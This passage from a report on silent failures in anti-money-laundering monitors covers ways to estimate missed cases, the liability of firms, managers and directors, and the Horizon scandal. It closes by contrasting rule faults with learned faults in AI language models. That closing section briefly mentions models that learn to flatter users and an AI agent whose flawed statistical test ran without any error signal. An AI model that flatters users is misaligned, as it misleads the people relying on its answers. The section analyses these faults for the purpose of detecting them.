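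Reviewers can find more missed cases to learn from by concentrating on riskier payments, but this makes it harder to rule out a problem that nobody suspects. Suppose that 100,000 of the 10 million unflagged payments come from high-risk customers, and that these contain all 1,000 missed cases. A simple random sample of 10,000 payments would find about one. If the reviewers instead take 5,000 payments from the high-risk group and 5,000 from the rest, they find about 50. But they have then checked only 5,000 of the other 9.9 million payments, and finding no missed cases among those 5,000 still leaves room for up to about 5,900 in that group.

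### Capture–recapture

Biologists have long estimated the size of animal populations by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The method, called capture–recapture, also works with two lists of cases.

Suppose a monitor finds 200 true cases and a separate audit finds 100, with 50 cases on both lists. The monitor found half of the audit's cases, so if the audit's cases are typical, it found half of all cases. That makes 400 in total. In general, if the lists contain n₁ and n₂ cases and share m of them, the estimated total is

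N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 200 × 100 / 50 = 400.

| | Audit finds it | Audit misses it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor finds it | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Monitor misses it | 50 | 150 (estimated) | 200 |
| Total | 100 | 300 | 400 |

The two lists together contain 250 different cases, so the estimate adds 150 that nobody has seen.

The study *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses a version of the formula by Chapman, which reduces an error that arises in small samples:

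N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

This gives 397 in the example. Chapman's estimate has a variance of (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2)), here about 1,126. The standard error is the square root of this, about 34, so the 95% range is roughly 330 to 460. The monitor's recall is its 200 cases divided by the estimated total, or about 50%.

In Italy's Marches region, a surveillance system monitored children for sudden limp paralysis, a possible sign of polio. According to *Two-Source Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Incidence of Acute Flaccid Paralysis*, the system recorded 0.54 cases a year per 100,000 children. Combining its data with hospital discharge records gave an estimate of 3.84, so the system had caught only about 14% of the cases.

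Errors in matching the lists can distort the estimated total. If staff fail to recognise 10 of the 50 shared cases, perhaps because names are spelled differently, m falls to 40 and the estimate rises to 500.

### When both detectors have the same blind spot

The calculation assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change a case's chance of being on the other. Suppose there are really 800 cases. Half involve foreign transfers, which both the monitor and the audit can detect, and half involve money orders, which neither can. Among the 400 foreign-transfer cases, the monitor finds 200 and the audit finds 100, including 50 that the monitor also finds.

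These are the same numbers as before, so the formula again gives 400. But the true total is 800, so the monitor's recall is 25% instead of 50%. A bigger audit would not correct the estimate. If it found 200 of the foreign-transfer cases, the monitor would have caught about 100 of them, and the formula would still give 200 × 200 / 100 = 400.

Even a partial blind spot can lower the estimate. If auditors tend to look at customers the monitor has already flagged, the overlap might rise from 50 to 80, and the estimate would fall to 250. The review *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* reports a suspected similar link in French disease statistics, because the hospital doctors who record a diagnosis are often also responsible for notifying the other registers. It recommends using at least three sources, because a third is needed to check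 whether two are independent.

Extra sources help, but they don't guarantee an unbiased estimate. In *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology*, Braeye, Verheagen and colleagues (2016) simulated 500 populations of 5,000 patients, with eight scenarios for how three surveillance systems detected cases. None of the five estimation methods was free of bias in every scenario. In the most complex one, methods that allowed for links between the systems came within 20% to 30% of the true total. Braeye and colleagues still encourage capture–recapture if researchers study those links first, though they note that earlier reviews called it an "act of faith". If a kind of case can't appear on any list, no statistical adjustment can recover it from the lists alone.

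A random sample solves much of this problem. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) pairs any existing list of cases with a second source, a random sample of the whole population. Because the sample is drawn without regard to the list, the two are independent by design, however biased the list is.

Among 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta, hospital reports had identified 64 whose cancer had come back. Staff then examined the records of 200 randomly chosen patients and found 31 recurrences, only 12 of which were among the 64. Chapman's formula estimates the total number of recurrences as 65 × 32 / 13 − 1 = 159.

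Doerfler and colleagues prefer to count the 64 known cases directly and estimate only the rest. The sample contained 188 patients who were not known cases, and 19 of them had a recurrence. Applying that rate to all 965 such patients gives an estimated 97.5 recurrences, or 161.5 with the known cases. The 95% range is 130 to 204, compared with 120 to 263 for Chapman's formula. The hospital reports therefore included about 40% of the estimated recurrences.

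A bank could do the same, but its true cases are much rarer than cancer recurrences. Suppose the imaginary bank counts its 400 true alerts directly and reviews 10,000 of its 995,000 unflagged payments. It would expect to find six missed cases, which suggests about 600 missed cases in total. The 95% range would be about 220 to 1,300, so recall could be between 24% and 65%. The estimate is imprecise, but it would still show that the monitor misses many cases, which precision alone can't show. As with any sample, it also depends on reviewers recognising a money-order scheme.

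### Signals from outside

People outside the monitoring process reveal some missed cases. The police may send a subpoena (a legal demand for records) about a customer the monitor never flagged, a regulator may ask about a trade, or an employee may report a suspicion. Firms A and B learned of their faults this way. Each time, the bank should check whether the monitor had raised an alert and, if not, whether the cause was missing data, a faulty rule, a threshold or a suppression. This adds little work because someone has to investigate the case anyway.

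A high share of known cases revealed by outsiders can be a sign of a wider problem. In the earlier example, where outsiders reveal one in six missed cases, losing half the feed raises their share from 20% to 40%.

FinCEN found that Bank of America relied on law enforcement and other financial institutions for much of its detection, according to International Business Times' *Bank of America Hit With $1.2 Billion Penalty Over Money Laundering Failures*. Legal 500 adds that the bank based customers' risk ratings on subpoenas instead of its own assessment, and advises banks to treat a high share of cases prompted by outsiders as a warning that their coverage is deficient.

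A monitor can miss most cases even when outsiders account for a low share of the known ones. For example, a monitor with a recall of 20% that finds 200 cases misses 800. If outsiders reveal only one in a hundred of those, they add eight cases, or about 4% of the known total. The share can also rise because the police have become more active while the monitor has stayed the same.

A bank can estimate its monitor's recall by checking what share of the cases found by outsiders, such as the police, the monitor had already flagged. If the police ask about 60 customers who turn out to be true cases, and the monitor had flagged 30 of them, its recall appears to be 50%. But the police search banks' suspicious activity reports, so some inquiries may have begun only because the monitor flagged the customer. If 20 of the 30 began with the bank's own reports, the bank should exclude them, which leaves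 10 flagged customers out of 40, or 25%. Even this figure applies only to the kinds of crime the police pursued.

### Lookbacks

In a lookback, a bank runs the repaired monitor over all the affected activity, compares the results with the original alerts, and investigates the differences. This gives a much better idea of the damage than a sample does, because it covers everything the failure affected and produces actual cases to report.

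A lookback, which runs the corrected monitor on old data, finds only what that monitor can detect. If a bank repairs a feed but still has no rule for money orders, the lookback will miss money-order schemes in the old data. It can also contain new mistakes, as Metro Bank's did. Testers can guard against this by adding known cases to the old data and checking that the lookback flags them.

Regulators often order lookbacks and want outsiders involved. The OCC's December 2024 order against Bank of America required an independent consultant and lookback reviews, as Vixio's *Latest Payments News* reported. FinCEN's October 2026 order also requires the bank to review past transactions with a third party, according to Mundo Now's *Bank of America Fine Tops $1.21 Billion Over Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2026). Such reviews routinely cost tens of millions of dollars and can take several years,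 according to the Mondaq article. The longer the fault goes unnoticed, the more the review costs.

### Which method finds which fault

A bank with a small budget should start with scheduled signals and reconciliation, then add seeded tests for its most important rules. These methods can't find a type of crime that nobody has written a rule or test for, so some random sampling is worth paying for even if most samples show no problems.

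| Method | Faults it can find | What it can miss | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scheduled signal | A stopped monitor or a job that did not run | Partial data loss, wrong logic | Low, but someone must respond |
| Reconciliation | Lost, duplicated or incomplete records | Sources not included, wrong logic | Low once automated |
| Seeded test | A break anywhere on the tested path, a rule that can't fire | Kinds of case that testers did not include | Moderate; needs realistic, changing cases |
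| Retest after each change | New faults in cases that used to work | Faults that the stored cases do not cover | Low per run, plus upkeep of the cases |
| Calibration | Badly placed thresholds and weights | Missing data, wrong code | Moderate |
| Below-threshold sampling | True cases that scored too low | Activity with no score | Moderate; hours of review per useful finding |
| Random sampling | Any kind of missed case that reviewers can recognise | Rare cases, unless the sample is huge | High; 2,500 hours for 10,000 payments at 15 minutes each |
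| Capture–recapture | Low overall recall | Blind spots that both sources share | Low if two lists exist, high if one must be a random sample |
| Outside signals | Faults of any kind, one case at a time | Whatever outsiders do not notice | Low, but often years late |
| Lookback | Past cases that a repaired monitor can detect | Cases that the repaired monitor still misses | Very high; often tens of millions of dollars |

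## Who answers for a monitor that failed

Many people can be involved in a silent failure, and they do not all answer for it in the same way. A person is causally responsible if their act or omission contributed to the failure, accountable if they have a duty to explain it and put it right, and legally liable if a court or regulator can sanction them for it.

The people who cause a monitoring failure are often not the ones who must answer for it. At UBS, the payments team that changed "FX RECEIVED" to "FX RCVD" helped cause the gap in monitoring, but nobody would expect that team to answer for the firm's money-laundering controls. Coinbase Europe had to explain the failure to the Central Bank of Ireland and pay the fine, although it neither wrote the faulty code nor ran the monitor.

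### Many hands, responsibility gaps and crumple zones

The political scientist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in 1980, writing about public officials. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to find anyone who deserves the blame. UBS is a good example. One system sent its file at 4 p.m., a team shortened a label, and other staff had designed a database that stored the recipient's details apart from the wire. Each of these was minor, and none of the people involved had to know what the others were doing.

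Managers at UBS could have made one team responsible for tracing the data back to its source, but did not. If a firm could reduce its liability by dividing the work more finely, it would have a reason to do so. This is a good argument for holding the firm liable even when no employee did anything very wrong. Thompson argued that officials can still be personally responsible for their own contributions, even when many people contributed to a failure.

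The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). In Matthias's view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. A machine that keeps learning while in use may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, so nobody can fairly be blamed.

None of the bank failures described so far contains such a gap. Firm B's staff could have read the line of code with the extra condition, and people at Bank of America chose the 20-point threshold. A monitor that is itself a trained model comes closer, because its operator may be unable to predict which cases it will miss. But the operator can still measure how often it misses seeded cases, and decides whether to keep relying on it. I think Matthias's argument can excuse an operator for a particular unpredictable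 error but not for failing to measure the error rate.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes cases in which a human operator takes the blame for an accident despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the automated system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

FirstEnergy's control-room operators had no working alarms, no procedure for checking whether alarms worked, and no word from the support staff who knew about the server failures. Blaming them alone for the blackout would make them a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they did not control. But one operator also dismissed a correct telephone report from a neighbouring company, and could easily have followed it up. Bank of America's investigators are a clearer case, since they could do nothing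 about groups of alerts that the software never showed them.

### Liability for a fault that nobody saw

A firm may object that it can't be at fault for something that none of its employees noticed. The argument against this has four steps:

1. The firm had a duty to know whether its monitor worked.
2. Reasonable tests would have shown that it did not.
3. The firm did not run those tests, or did not act on the results.
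4. The firm is therefore at fault, even if nobody there knew about the particular defect.

The requirement of independent testing gives US banks a duty to test their monitors. Deciding which tests are reasonable is harder. American negligence law has a rough formula for this, which Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Omitting a precaution is negligent when B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of that harm.

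Suppose a yearly seeded test of one rule costs $5,000, the rule has a 2% chance of being dead in any year, and a dead rule does $1 million of harm. Then P × L is $20,000, which is more than the test costs, so the firm should pay for it. Financial regulators don't calculate fault this way, and nobody can estimate the harm from missed money laundering well in dollars. But the formula helps explain why Firm A's disconnected news feed is harder to excuse than Firm B's coding mistake. Almost any test of Firm A's insider-dealing rule would have exposed the fault, whereas Firm B needed a test with a bond that it had not traded on the day of the price move.

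A firm might also say that its competitors test no better, and about half of the nine banks in the FCA's review did focus mainly on calibration. Judge Learned Hand rejected a similar defence in 1932. Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios and so missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners provided radios at the time, but the court held the owners of these two liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution.

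### Hindsight

Once people know about a fault, the test that would have found it looks obvious. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski asked participants whether a city should have paid for a precaution against flooding. Three quarters of those who didn't know the outcome thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the expense, but most of those who were told a flood had happened thought the city was negligent.

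Firm B could reasonably complain that its monitor contained many details that might have been wrong, and the regulator wrote about the one that was. A fairer approach is to ask what a good testing programme would have included before anyone knew of the fault. Almost any programme would include reconciling the feed and checking that each rule can fire. A careful firm would also vary every detail that should make no difference, so Firm B is still open to criticism, but less than Firm A.

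The hindsight objection has little force when a firm's own staff recorded the problem at the time, as in a test report from 2020.

### Does liability discourage testing?

A more serious objection is that a firm that looks for faults creates evidence against itself. Brokers, like banks, need only a reason to suspect before they must file a report. In its case against Merrill, the SEC concluded from the firm's sampling results that Merrill had at least "reason to suspect" that some groups below 20 points would lead to reports. A broker that had never sampled below its threshold would have given the SEC much less evidence.

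Suppose a firm thinks there is a 10% chance that its monitor has a hidden fault. A thorough test costs $1 million. If the test finds a fault, the lookback and the penalty come to $20 million. The expected cost of testing is

$1 million + 10% × $20 million = $3 million.

If the firm does not test, outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering any fault, and the bill is then $80 million. The expected cost of not testing is

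10% × 20% × $80 million = $1.6 million.

A firm that cared only about money would not test. A regulator could change that in several ways. If it cut the bill for faults that firms find themselves to $5 million, testing would cost $1.5 million on average. If it doubled the bill for faults that outsiders find, not testing would cost $3.2 million. It could also fine firms for not testing, whether or not their monitors have faults. A 50% chance of a $3 million fine would raise the cost of not testing to $3.1 million.

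Penalising firms for not testing works even if nobody ever discovers the fault, and silent failures may be very unlikely to be discovered. The US requirement for independent testing is one such rule. Regulators also reduce penalties, and when the SEC accepted Merrill's settlement it considered the firm's cooperation, its lower threshold and its review of old alerts. The objection is therefore a reason to design penalties carefully, but it does little to excuse firms that didn't look.

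### What "wilful" means

The Bank Secrecy Act has much higher penalties for wilful violations than for negligent ones. Before adjustments for inflation, a negligent violation costs a financial institution up to $500. A wilful one costs up to $25,000 or the amount of the transaction, whichever is larger, with a limit of $100,000. For 8,900 missed reports, the maximum would be about $4.5 million if the failures were negligent and between $222.5 million and $890 million if they were wilful.

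A violation need not be deliberate to count as wilful in civil law. In its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2021), which concerns the US bank Capital One, FinCEN explains that it need only show "reckless disregard or willful blindness", which roughly means ignoring an obvious risk or taking care not to find out. It does not have to show that anyone knew the conduct was illegal or had a bad motive.

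In the Capital One case, two coding faults had different legal results. Both affected the bank's business with about 90 to 150 cheque-cashing shops in New York and New Jersey. Its software used a "cash" code to identify the large cash transactions the bank had to report. The bank had not assigned that code to armoured-car cash deliveries for a number of these shops. It therefore failed to report about 50,000 transactions worth over $16 billion, and FinCEN treated this as negligence.

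The other fault affected a report on cheques above $9,000, which Capital One had developed to help its analysts spot suspicious activity. In December 2010 a change in how the bank coded its data removed several customers from the report. They included the businesses of Domenick Pucillo, the highest-risk customer in the group, who later pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money as an associate of the Genovese crime family. Another change in August 2012 removed all the remaining customers. Analysts told technical support in September 2012, but the bank did not repair the report until July 2013.

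FinCEN counted the broken cheque report among the bank's wilful failures, along with weak investigations and a habit of accepting implausible explanations from the business side. The missing "cash" code may well have hidden more money from the authorities. FinCEN seems to have treated the cheque report more severely because analysts had reported the fault and the bank left it unfixed for another ten months.

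### What Bank of America knew

Bank of America's own samples had shown by April 2020 that its monitor was missing suspicious activity. The bank knew for years that such activity was not reaching its investigators, according to Treasury's account of the OCC findings, which International Business Times UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties* (2026) summarises. Another sign was that, for several years, outside events such as subpoenas and police inquiries prompted more than a third of its investigations, as Legal 500 reports.

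In 2022 compliance employees also recommended closing the accounts of one of the two online car auctions that received large numbers of money orders. They cited more than 100 money-laundering cases and said the bank could not understand where the customer's funds came from. The team that managed the relationship objected, calling the auction "a large and valued client". In March 2023 the bank adopted a plan to reduce the risk instead of closing the accounts.

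In the same year, the global head of financial crimes directed a senior manager to repeat a test of Event Processor that had produced an unfavourable result. The software passed the repeat test.

Repeating only the tests with unwelcome results makes a faulty monitor more likely to pass. Suppose a test detects a real fault 80% of the time, so a faulty monitor has a 20% chance of passing. If managers repeat every failed test once and accept a pass on either attempt, that chance rises to 1 − 0.8² = 36%, assuming the two results are independent. When there is a good reason to repeat a test, such as a badly chosen sample, the tester can guard against this by writing down what was wrong with the original test before repeating it, and by reporting both results.

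The repeat also makes it very hard to claim that nobody saw the failure. Under the four-step argument, the bank had run reasonable tests but had not acted on the results for more than three years. Many people worked on Event Processor, but in this case a named office gave a specific instruction.

### The penalties and the bank's reply

The first formal order, in December 2024, carried no fine. The OCC (2024) ordered Bank of America to correct deficiencies in its anti-money-laundering and sanctions controls, including its independent testing. The bank neither admitted nor denied the charges, according to Bloomberg Law's *BofA Reaches Anti-Money-Laundering Consent Agreement With OCC* (2024).

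In October 2026, FinCEN assessed a $1.2 billion penalty and the OCC assessed one of $750 million. According to International Business Times, the OCC's penalty counts towards FinCEN's, which leaves $450 million for FinCEN. A separate sanctions settlement of $11.6 million brings the total to about $1.21 billion. Adding the three announced figures gives $1.96 billion because it counts the OCC's $750 million twice.

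This time, the bank admitted to wilfully violating the Bank Secrecy Act. Under the civil definition of "wilful", this does not mean anyone at the bank wanted to help money launderers. According to the Greek news article *Πρόστιμο μαμούθ $1,2 δισ. στην Bank of America*, published by Proto Thema, the US Justice Department brought no parallel charges, though it had in the earlier cases against the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and the Canadian bank TD.

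Bank of America replied that "we are responsible for getting it right", in a statement that Business Today published. The bank said it had invested billions of dollars in technology, had thousands of employees working against financial crime and was far along with the necessary repairs. A spokesperson added that the bank files hundreds of thousands of suspicious activity reports each year, according to The Straits Times' *US fines Bank of America US$1.2b for anti-money laundering violations*.

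This is some evidence that the bank took the subject seriously. It is also consistent with all the regulators' findings, because a bank can file hundreds of thousands of reports and still leave a known gap open. The OCC found that the bank was still failing to escalate alerts more than a year after the 2024 order. Treasury's sanctions office gave no credit for cooperation or repairs, and FinCEN criticised the bank for unreasonable delays in producing information.

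Whether $1.2 billion is enough to deter other banks depends on how likely they think they are to be caught. A bank that saves $450 million by not hiring 750 investigators for six years, and risks a $1.21 billion penalty, would lose money on average only if its chance of being caught were above 450 / 1,210, or about 37%. The true threshold is lower because a bank that is caught must also pay for lookbacks and consultants. Nobody knows what share of silent failures regulators find.

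### A broken promise and a late notice

UBS Financial Services paid FinCEN $14.5 million in 2018, partly for weak monitoring of foreign-currency wires. It assured the agency that it would soon fix the problem. It neither did so nor disclosed that it hadn't, so FinCEN learned of the continuing failure only from an investigation that followed a regulatory examination. The new penalty, in August 2026, was $125 million, and UBS also admitted wilful violations.

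Some of the faults in UBS's new monitor, such as the changed label, could have happened at a careful firm. But a silent fault is less excusable when the firm already knows about an earlier one. A firm that has paid a penalty for failing to monitor a particular kind of wire has every reason to check that those wires reach its new system. To encourage UBS to check properly from now on, FinCEN will waive up to $15 million of the penalty to cover the cost of an independent review if UBS completes the review and carries out its recommendations.

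Coinbase repaired its coding errors within weeks of finding them, which is much better than either UBS or Bank of America. Its trouble came from what happened afterwards. The Central Bank of Ireland gives this sequence:

- In August 2021 and April 2022, the US sister company that ran the monitor, Coinbase Inc., found the errors. It did not tell Coinbase Europe.
- In June 2022 the Coinbase group decided to give priority to other regulatory problems at Coinbase Inc., which delayed the lookback.
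- In December 2022 the Central Bank registered Coinbase Europe. The company had disclosed a backlog of alerts due to rapid growth, but it didn't yet know that five rules had failed.
- In February 2023 Coinbase Inc. sent Coinbase Europe a document that described the failure. Coinbase Europe did not ask about its effects until May.
- In August 2023 Coinbase Europe filed a risk questionnaire that still blamed its late alerts on changes in customer numbers and transactions.
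- On 27 October 2023 a senior manager told the board, and on 21 November the company told the Central Bank.

The Central Bank heard about the failure 27 months after Coinbase Inc. found the first error, and about six months after senior managers at Coinbase Europe knew of it. In May 2023, staff had exchanged messages about how regulators, including the Central Bank, might react to delays in the lookback. The Central Bank did not know at the time that the lookback existed.

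The difference between a backlog and a broken rule matters to a regulator because someone will eventually review the flagged activity in a backlog, while a broken rule produces no alerts to review. In the Central Bank of Ireland's *The Central Bank takes enforcement action against Coinbase Europe Limited* (2025), a deputy governor said that firms must report system failures without delay so that others can manage the risk. The bank treated Coinbase Europe's late notice as an aggravating factor. It set a penalty of €30.7 million and reduced it by 30%, to €21.5 million, because the firm settled. The High Court later confirmed the sanctions.

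Misleading a regulator makes a monitoring failure more serious. In March 2026 FinCEN imposed an $80 million penalty on a broker-dealer that had allegedly backdated nearly 400 documents in response to regulators' questions. The US law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says the backdating turned long-standing weaknesses into an aggravated case.

### Individuals

Penalties against a company fall largely on its shareholders. Bank of America said its $1.2 billion charge would reduce quarterly income by about 17 cents a share. Some shareholders must have bought their shares after the failures. This is one reason regulators sometimes pursue individuals as well.

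Thomas Haider was the chief compliance officer of MoneyGram, a US money-transfer company, until 2008. Fraudsters were persuading victims to send money through MoneyGram outlets, and some outlets were involved in the schemes. FinCEN accused Haider of failing to close outlets despite strong evidence against them. It also said he had organised the compliance programme so that the fraud department's information about outlets generally did not reach the analysts who filed suspicious activity reports.

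FinCEN assessed a $1 million penalty against Haider in 2014. Haider argued that the law allowed such a penalty only against the company, but a federal judge disagreed in 2016. The parties settled in 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money-transfer companies. More recently, FinCEN imposed a $100,000 penalty on Gyanendra Kumar Asre for wilful violations and barred him for five years from taking part in the affairs of any financial institution covered by the Bank Secrecy Act.

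Elish's account suggests asking whether the person had the authority to prevent the failure. Haider had the power to close outlets and to connect the two departments, so the term "crumple zone" does not fit well. It would fit the Bank of America employees who recommended closing the auction customer's account, if a regulator had punished them because compliance was their job. People may also refuse compliance jobs that carry personal liability without a budget or the power to overrule a sales team.

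Under the UK's regime for senior managers at banks, firms must give each manager defined responsibilities, and regulators can act against a manager who did not take reasonable steps in their area of responsibility. This does a lot to reduce the problem of many hands, because the firm has to name the responsible person before anything goes wrong.

As chief information officer of the UK bank TSB, Carlos Abarca was responsible for managing its technology suppliers. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' records to a new platform run by SABIS, a company in the same Spanish banking group. The platform failed, and many customers lost access to their accounts. UK regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' soundness, fined Abarca £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB adequately supervised SABIS. He had relied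 on SABIS's assurances that it was ready without checking them well enough.

Customers noticed that failure immediately, so it was not silent. The same reasoning would apply to a manager who accepted a supplier's word that a monitor was working. The manager would have even less excuse, because no customer would call to complain if the monitor failed.

### Directors

Directors are less directly involved with the monitor, and the law holds them to a lower standard. Many large US companies, including Bank of America's parent, are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. The standard comes from a 1996 case about the healthcare company Caremark. Directors are liable if they made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or if they set one up and then consciously ignored it. Carelessness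 is not enough for liability, because the directors must have known that they were not doing their job.

In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard. AmSouth, a US bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its employees had failed to file suspicious activity reports. The court dismissed the shareholders' claim because AmSouth's board had set up a reasonable reporting system and the shareholders could not point to warnings that the directors had ignored. Directors will often avoid liability for a truly silent failure for the same reason, since a warning that never reached them can't show bad faith.

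Delaware courts have since allowed more of these claims to proceed. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) followed the deaths of three people who had eaten contaminated Blue Bell ice cream. Managers had received positive tests for listeria, but the board had no committee or regular process for discussing food safety. The company pointed out that it was subject to food-safety regulation and inspections. The court reasoned that this did not show that the board itself had tried to monitor the company's most important risk.

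A Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss the subject. The judge let the claim against the directors proceed, and they settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

These cases give directors a reason to ask for regular reports on a bank's monitoring, including what it misses, but they do not make directors liable for a bad threshold. A shareholder who sued Bank of America's directors over Event Processor would probably have to show that the poor test results reached the board and that the directors knowingly did nothing about them.

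### Monitoring by an affiliate or supplier

A firm can pay another company to run its monitor, but it usually can't transfer its legal duties. Merrill relied on Bank of America's software and staff, but the SEC said Merrill "retained all responsibility" for its reports.

| Firm with the legal duty | Who ran the monitoring or set its rules | Sanction on the firm | Action against the other company |
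| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merrill (2023) | Its parent company | $6 million to the SEC and $6 million to FINRA | The SEC charged the parent as well |
| Merrill (2026) | Bank of America | $7.5 million | $1.2 billion penalty for Bank of America's own violations |
| Coinbase Europe (2025) | Coinbase Inc. | €21.5 million | $50 million penalty in New York in 2023, and $50 million to spend on compliance |

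In the 2023 case, according to the SEC (2023), Merrill's parent had taken over writing Merrill's reporting policies and filing its reports. The parent then used the wrong dollar threshold for a decade. In 2017, the SEC had also brought a case over missing reports, so the 2026 order was its third against Merrill.

The SEC found in 2026 that Merrill acted "willfully". Merrill did not admit the findings. The word has yet another meaning in securities law, where it requires only that the person with the duty "knows what he is doing". This is even easier to prove than reckless disregard. The authorities in the Merrill and Bank of America cases therefore did not necessarily prove the same thing, even though the word "wilful" appears in both.

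A firm should remain responsible for monitoring even when another company does the work. Otherwise, any firm could avoid liability by hiring a company outside the regulator's reach. This may seem unfair to Coinbase Europe, which was penalised for errors that its sister company made and did not mention, but Coinbase Europe could have done more to protect itself. The New York regulator had found significant deficiencies in Coinbase Inc.'s compliance programme in September 2020, before Irish money-laundering law applied to Coinbase Europe, and the Central Bank concluded that Coinbase Europe should have known about that regulator's concerns.

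A firm in this position needs a contract that requires the supplier to report faults within days, and the right to see test results. It can also run its own seeded tests through the supplier's system. Firm A could have done that with the monitor it bought, without knowing how the supplier had written it.

### Who has to prove that the computer worked?

In all of these bank cases, the authorities could compel the firms to produce internal records. People without that power may be unable to prove that a system was faulty, even if they are sure it was, so the outcome can depend heavily on who bears the burden of proof.

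Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people who ran or worked in UK post offices were convicted on evidence from Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them, accusing them of theft, fraud or false accounting after Horizon showed shortfalls in their branch accounts. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

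Horizon reported losses that did not exist, rather than missing real ones. But its faults were still silent to the sub-postmasters, who saw only a shortfall on the screen, and the Post Office treated that shortfall as correct. This is the clearest moral crumple zone in the report, because the sub-postmasters took the blame for errors in software they had no control over.

English law made their defence harder. Until 2000, a party that wanted to use a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing this rule. It considered the rule impractical and relied partly on the view that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or caused by wrong data entry. After the repeal, courts presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

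A defendant could challenge the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence needed to do so. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, and the Court of Appeal found in 2021 that the Post Office had failed to disclose material about Horizon's reliability to the people it prosecuted.

The presumption can also be a poor guide when a system is right nearly all the time. Suppose 12,000 branches each submit monthly accounts for 15 years, which makes 2.16 million accounts. If the software creates a large false shortfall in one account out of 10,000, and theft causes a real one in one out of 20,000, there will be 216 false shortfalls and 108 real ones. The software gets 99.99% of accounts right, but two thirds of the large shortfalls are false. A court that sees only the accounts with shortfalls should pay attention to the share of shortfalls that are false.

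Prosecutors could reasonably reply that they can't prove the reliability of every phone and cash machine in every trial. Marshall and colleagues, a group of lawyers and computer scientists, suggested a compromise in *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2021). The party relying on a computer would first disclose the computer's known faults, error logs and audits, and would have to prove more only if that material was missing or gave reason for doubt. A bank that already reconciles its data and keeps its test results could meet this requirement at little extra cost.

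The presumption was still in force in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether to change it for criminal cases. The ministry collected responses until April.

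## How faults in learned behaviour differ from faults in rules

The bugs in Horizon, like the faults at the banks, were errors in software that people had written, and a programmer with access could find and correct them. A deployed AI model can misbehave even when its code contains no error. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token using billions of numbers called weights, which training sets through many small adjustments. If training teaches the model to flatter people, the flattery comes from many weights that also help it answer questions about chemistry.

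A rule fault is an error in written logic, settings or data feeds that someone can locate and correct, whereas a learned fault is unwanted behaviour that a model learned in training and that no single line of code contains.

### Five differences

An engineer can usually locate a fault in a rule, such as the label that a payments team changed at UBS. When the fault is in learned behaviour, developers can often name influences, such as the training data or how they scored the model's answers, but they usually can't say which part of the model produces the behaviour.

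Written rules also normally fail the same way every time on the same input. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer once and a bad one the next time. If a model gives a harmful answer to some question 2% of the time, a single test has a 98% chance of missing it. A tester would have to ask the question 149 times for a 95% chance of seeing the harmful answer at least once.

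Correcting a fault in learned behaviour is also more likely to have side effects than correcting a rule. Removing the extra condition from Firm B's bond rule affects only the alerts that the condition blocked. Retraining a model to flatter less adjusts weights that it also uses for other tasks, so the developers have to check whether it has become rude or worse at mathematics.

Nobody has ground truth for money laundering, whatever kind of monitor a bank uses. But Firm B had a description of what its rule should do, and comparing the code with it settled whether the rule was faulty. Nobody has a similar description of exactly when encouragement becomes flattery. Some learned faults can be checked against a clear right answer, but they may still produce no error signal. Jackson and Khan, writing for the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, describe an AI agent that ran a statistical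 test without looking up how many records each group contained. It used a sample size of five, the number of boroughs in the data, and all its code ran without error. If each group had 500 records, the test statistic would be ten times too small.

Finally, a corrected rule stays corrected until someone changes the software around it, and rerunning old test cases will usually show if the fault comes back. A correction to learned behaviour may not survive the next round of training, and AI companies retrain their models often. Businesses that build on another company's model may not know that it has changed. Bajaj describes how developers using OpenAI's GPT-4 reported on forums in March 2023 that its coding style and the way it followed instructions had changed without any announcement. The reports came about a week after the change began.

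### Where the line blurs

A bank could fit the points in a system like Event Processor to past cases instead of choosing them by judgement. If the resulting weight for money orders were too low, the fault would be learned, but anyone could read the number and raise it. A model with a dozen weights is therefore much closer to a written rule than to a language model, even though both models learn from data.

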